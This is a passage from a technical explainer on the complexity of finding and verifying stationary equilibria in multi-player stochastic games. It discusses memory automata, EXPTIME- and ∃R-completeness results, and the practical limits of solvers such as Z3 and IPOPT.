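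All these methods need an explicit model of the game. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses learning to find strategies that satisfy equilibrium constraints. Its objectives are probability thresholds, like the payoff demands in the constrained existence problem.

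## What do the hardness results mean for checking a real system?

Someone with a model of a system can ask three questions about its stationary equilibria, and only two of them are hard.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is this given profile an equilibrium that meets the demands? | polynomial time, if its probabilities are ordinary fractions |
| Does any such profile exist? | ∃R-complete |
| Does every equilibrium have a certain property? | complement of an ∃R-complete problem, so equally hard |

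### Checking a given profile

Engineers often start with a candidate strategy profile, such as the protocol they plan to install. The check that Ummels and Wojtczak use for positional profiles also works for stationary ones if the probabilities are rational, because the players' choices can then be treated as chance moves. It requires solving one Markov chain for the payoffs and one Markov decision process for each player.

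Suppose that each player in the three-player cycle game passes half the time. Let x, y and z be Player 1's expected payoffs when the token is with Players 1, 2 and 3. The Markov chain gives

x = 1/6 + y/2,  y = 1/2 + z/2,  z = x/2.

The solution is x = 10/21, y = 13/21 and z = 5/21. The token starts with each player equally often, so Player 1's expected payoff is the average, 4/9. In the Markov decision process, Player 1 can choose freely, so the first equation becomes x = max(1/3, y). This gives x = y = 2/3 and z = 1/3, with an average of 5/9. Player 1 would gain 1/9 by always passing, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

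A failed check also identifies a player and a positional strategy that would give that player a higher expected reward. Anyone can confirm the gain by solving one more Markov chain.

### Adding memory to the graph

The same method can check controllers with memory if the graph has a copy of every node for each memory state. This larger graph is the product of the game and a memory automaton, the rule that updates the memory state as the token moves.

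Take the five-node game with the extra arrow from b back to a, and two memory states, "new" and "seen". The memory switches to "seen" after the first visit to b. There are 2 · 5 = 10 pairs, and the token can reach eight of them:

- (new, a), (new, b), (seen, a) and (seen, b);
- the terminal where Player 1 stops, in either memory state;
- the terminals (1, 1) and (0, 1), in the state "seen" only.

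Returning the token on the first visit and choosing (1, 1) on the second is now a positional strategy, with one arrow at (new, b) and another at (seen, b).

If the designer has not fixed the memory rule, an algorithm that searches for an equilibrium must guess the rule too. Here only the rule's behaviour at a and b matters, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possibilities. If no equilibrium exists with two memory states, one may still exist with three.

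The product grows in proportion to the number of memory states, but that number doubles with each yes-or-no fact that the players remember. For a game with three players, 100 nodes and 300 arrows, the sizes are:

| Yes-or-no facts remembered | Memory states | Nodes in the product | Unknowns in the polynomial system, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 900 |
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 8 | 800 | 7,200 |
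| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 921,600 |

Checking a profile in the last row means solving sparse linear systems with about 100,000 unknowns, which is routine, but finding one means solving a polynomial system with up to 921,600 unknowns.

### Many small memories and a deadline

Ummels and Wojtczak let all players share one memory. If each player has a separate memory, the number of joint states is the product of the players' numbers of states. Ten controllers with four states each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states, although a short table describes each controller.

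Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, study how hard the check is when the input is this compact. Each agent wants to reach a goal state before a deadline, and a small automaton describes each agent's strategy. The deadline is written as an ordinary number, so a few digits can represent millions of steps. The graph for the check has a node for every combination of game state, joint memory state and time. With 50 game states, the ten controllers above and a deadline of 1,000 steps, that is about 52 billion nodes.

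Rajasekaran and Vardi prove that checking whether such a profile is a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete. The problem can therefore be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time, and this doesn't depend on a conjecture such as P ≠ NP. The exponential-time algorithm applies the usual method to the full graph, solving a Markov chain and then a Markov decision process for each agent.

Their hardness proof uses a machine with n memory cells. At some steps the machine has a free choice, and at others every branch must lead to acceptance. Deciding whether such a machine accepts is EXPTIME-complete. The proof builds a game as follows:

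1. Each of n agents stores the contents of one cell, and together they act out the machine's run. They win whatever happens, so they have no reason to deviate.
2. One more agent can take a gamble that wins with probability 1 − (1/4)^(F−1), where F is the deadline. Otherwise, this agent starts the run and makes the free choices, while coin tosses pick the branches. The agent then wins if the machine accepts.
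3. The profile to check tells this agent to take the gamble.

If the machine accepts, the agent could win with certainty by starting the run, so the profile is not an equilibrium. If the machine does not accept, every way of making the free choices fails on some branch, and the coin flips lead to that branch with probability at least (1/2)^(F−1), so the gamble is the better option.

Subgame perfection is a stronger condition than Nash equilibrium, but it may be easier to check, since checking it needs only polynomial memory. If a profile is not subgame-perfect, there is a last time step at which some agent's choice is not optimal. Everything after that step is optimal, so the agent gains by changing that one choice. An algorithm can guess the position and the new choice, then compute the two winning probabilities digit by digit without storing the whole graph. For the Nash condition, only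 gains measured from the start of the game count, and an agent may have to change a very large number of choices to gain anything.

With stationary strategies and no deadline, the graph is just the game itself, and checking a profile takes polynomial time.

### Should controllers have memory?

Asadi and colleagues defend bounded memory on practical grounds. Strategies with a lot of memory require complex controllers that are hard to implement, while a stationary controller is a table with one row for each node. If some memory is necessary, the designer can encode it in the graph.

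Henzinger and Thejaswini object that a robot with a stationary strategy would act the same way each time it returned to a place, and that adding memory makes the graph too large. K. S. Thejaswini co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement has more to do with applications than with schools of thought.

Strictly, a stationary robot repeats its probabilities, not necessarily its action, but this can be just as bad. Suppose a robot in a corridor must fetch a parcel from a store on the left and deliver it to a customer on the right, and fails if it reaches the customer without the parcel. If it goes left with probability p < 1 on every visit to the corridor, it succeeds with probability p. To succeed 99% of the time, it makes 99 trips to the store on average. If p = 1, it never delivers the parcel.

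One bit of memory solves the problem, but in a terminal-reward game the graph must already record that bit, because the reward at the customer's node depends on it. The same is true in Henzinger and Thejaswini's model, where players' rewards depend on the terminal they reach. Once the graph records everything that affects the rewards, a single robot facing only chance needs no additional memory.

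With several players, stationary strategies can achieve less than strategies with memory, because players cannot remember who broke an agreement. In one of Ummels and Wojtczak's games, for example, Player 3 needs memory to win. But unrestricted memory can be impractical, because the strategies that Henzinger and Thejaswini's approximate method finds may depend on everything that happened over thousands of moves, and a controller that follows such a strategy would be very hard to build.

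### Some equilibria and every equilibrium

For a system with independent agents, a verifier usually wants to know that nothing bad happens in any equilibrium. Hansen and Sølvsten's eight-player game shows that this is as hard as finding an equilibrium. Player 8 wins with certainty exactly when nobody leaves before the main game. So the statement "in every stationary equilibrium, somebody might leave early" is true exactly when the polynomial equations encoded in the game have no solution. An algorithm that could decide such statements could also decide whether any given system of polynomial equations has a solution.

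One suitable profile proves that a good equilibrium exists. One bad equilibrium disproves the claim that all equilibria are safe, but testing any number of equilibria can't prove that claim.

A stationary equilibrium is still an equilibrium when players have memory, because memory doesn't help anyone deviate profitably from it. But a claim that holds for every stationary equilibrium may not hold for equilibria in which players use memory. In the game where Player 3 needs memory to win, a verifier who considered only stationary equilibria would conclude that Player 3 always loses, which is dangerously wrong if Player 3 is an attacker who can keep a log.

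### What ∃R-completeness rules out

A polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a suitable stationary equilibrium exists would make every problem in ∃R, and therefore every problem in NP, solvable in polynomial time. So no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

The hardness also limits the use of SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable and often handle very large formulas. If every game could be translated into such a formula in polynomial time, the problem would be in NP, and NP would equal ∃R. Other translations exist, but they may produce a formula exponentially larger than the game.

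Limiting precision avoids this obstacle, for example by requiring every probability to be a fraction whose numerator and denominator have at most 20 digits each. A profile is then short enough to guess and easy to check, so the search is in NP and a SAT solver can do it. The search is still NP-hard, because Ummels and Wojtczak's games for logical formulas have a positional solution whenever they have a stationary one. However, a negative answer rules out only equilibria within that precision. In the 28-node game for x₁²/2 − x₂², the answer would be no however many digits were allowed, although an exact equilibrium exists.

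Asadi and colleagues point out that irrational probabilities are a problem in practice because choices that use them are hard to simulate. A controller that stores a fixed number of digits can't run a strategy with such probabilities exactly. Rajasekaran and Vardi assume finite precision because real programs have no alternative.

A program can avoid the problem by computing the digits of 2 − √2 as it needs them. In binary, this number begins 0.100101. The program tosses a fair coin for each digit of a random number and stops at the first digit that differs from this expansion. If the random number is smaller, the program takes the arrow, which happens with probability exactly 2 − √2. Each toss ends the comparison with probability 1/2, so the program needs two tosses on average.

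This still requires perfectly fair coins. Slightly biased coins would generally produce an ε-equilibrium, which is usually good enough for an engineer. Some exact equilibria contain probabilities such as 1/2¹⁰²⁴, and no practical test could distinguish an arrow with that probability from one the controller never uses.

### Small games and games with structure

∃R-completeness describes how the worst cases behave as games grow, so it doesn't imply that any particular game is hard. Some classes of games, such as two-player trees without chance nodes, can be easy at any size.

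Hansen and Sølvsten's hard games are large compared with the equations they encode. For ten equations in ten unknowns, the players own 6,030 nodes. Before any simplification, the polynomial system for that game would have 84,420 unknowns just for the payoffs at those nodes. Solving the ten equations directly would be much easier, so it helps to look for structure in a game before giving it to a solver.

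Chance nodes add little difficulty if the players have few decisions. For each arrow from a player's node into a network of chance nodes, linear equations give the probability that the token next reaches each player's node, and the expected rewards from plays that end before reaching one. A model with 10,000 chance nodes and six decision nodes therefore reduces to a game with six decision nodes. If the numbers of players, decision nodes and arrows at those nodes are fixed, the number of unknowns is fixed too, and algorithms can decide in polynomial time whether the polynomial system has a solution.

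### How far solvers get

Of the two kinds of software that search for solutions of polynomial systems, only complete solvers can also prove that there are none. The classical complete method is cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which George Collins introduced in 1975. It divides the space of possible values into regions where no polynomial changes sign and tests one point in each. For the polynomial x² − 2, there are five regions: the two roots, the interval between them and the two outer intervals. The number of regions can grow doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns. Z3 and similar solvers try values one unknown at a time and, after a failure, exclude a whole region around the failed values, so they usually examine far fewer regions.

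Numerical optimisers such as IPOPT start from a guess and improve it step by step. They can handle many more unknowns, but they may miss a solution, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

In the PRISM-games experiments, Z3 left thousands of supports to IPOPT, even though the small games with three players and five actions per player have at most 15 unknown probabilities. Z3 might have settled more of them with a time limit above 20 milliseconds per support.

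Larger graphs have many more possible supports for a stationary equilibrium. In the 28-node game, each node has two arrows and a player can use either or both, so there are 3²⁸ supports, or about 23 trillion. Trying them all at 20 milliseconds each would take about 14,500 years. But the payoff demands imply that nobody ever leaves, which fixes the choices at 18 of the nodes. That leaves only Player 1's ten nodes, which have 59,049 supports and would take about 20 minutes to check.

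Because checking a candidate equilibrium is easy, an engineer can search for one with any numerical method, even an unreliable one. The engineer can then round the candidate's probabilities to fractions and compute exactly how much each player could gain by deviating. A claim about every equilibrium can't be checked this way and needs a complete solver or a proof that uses the structure of the game.
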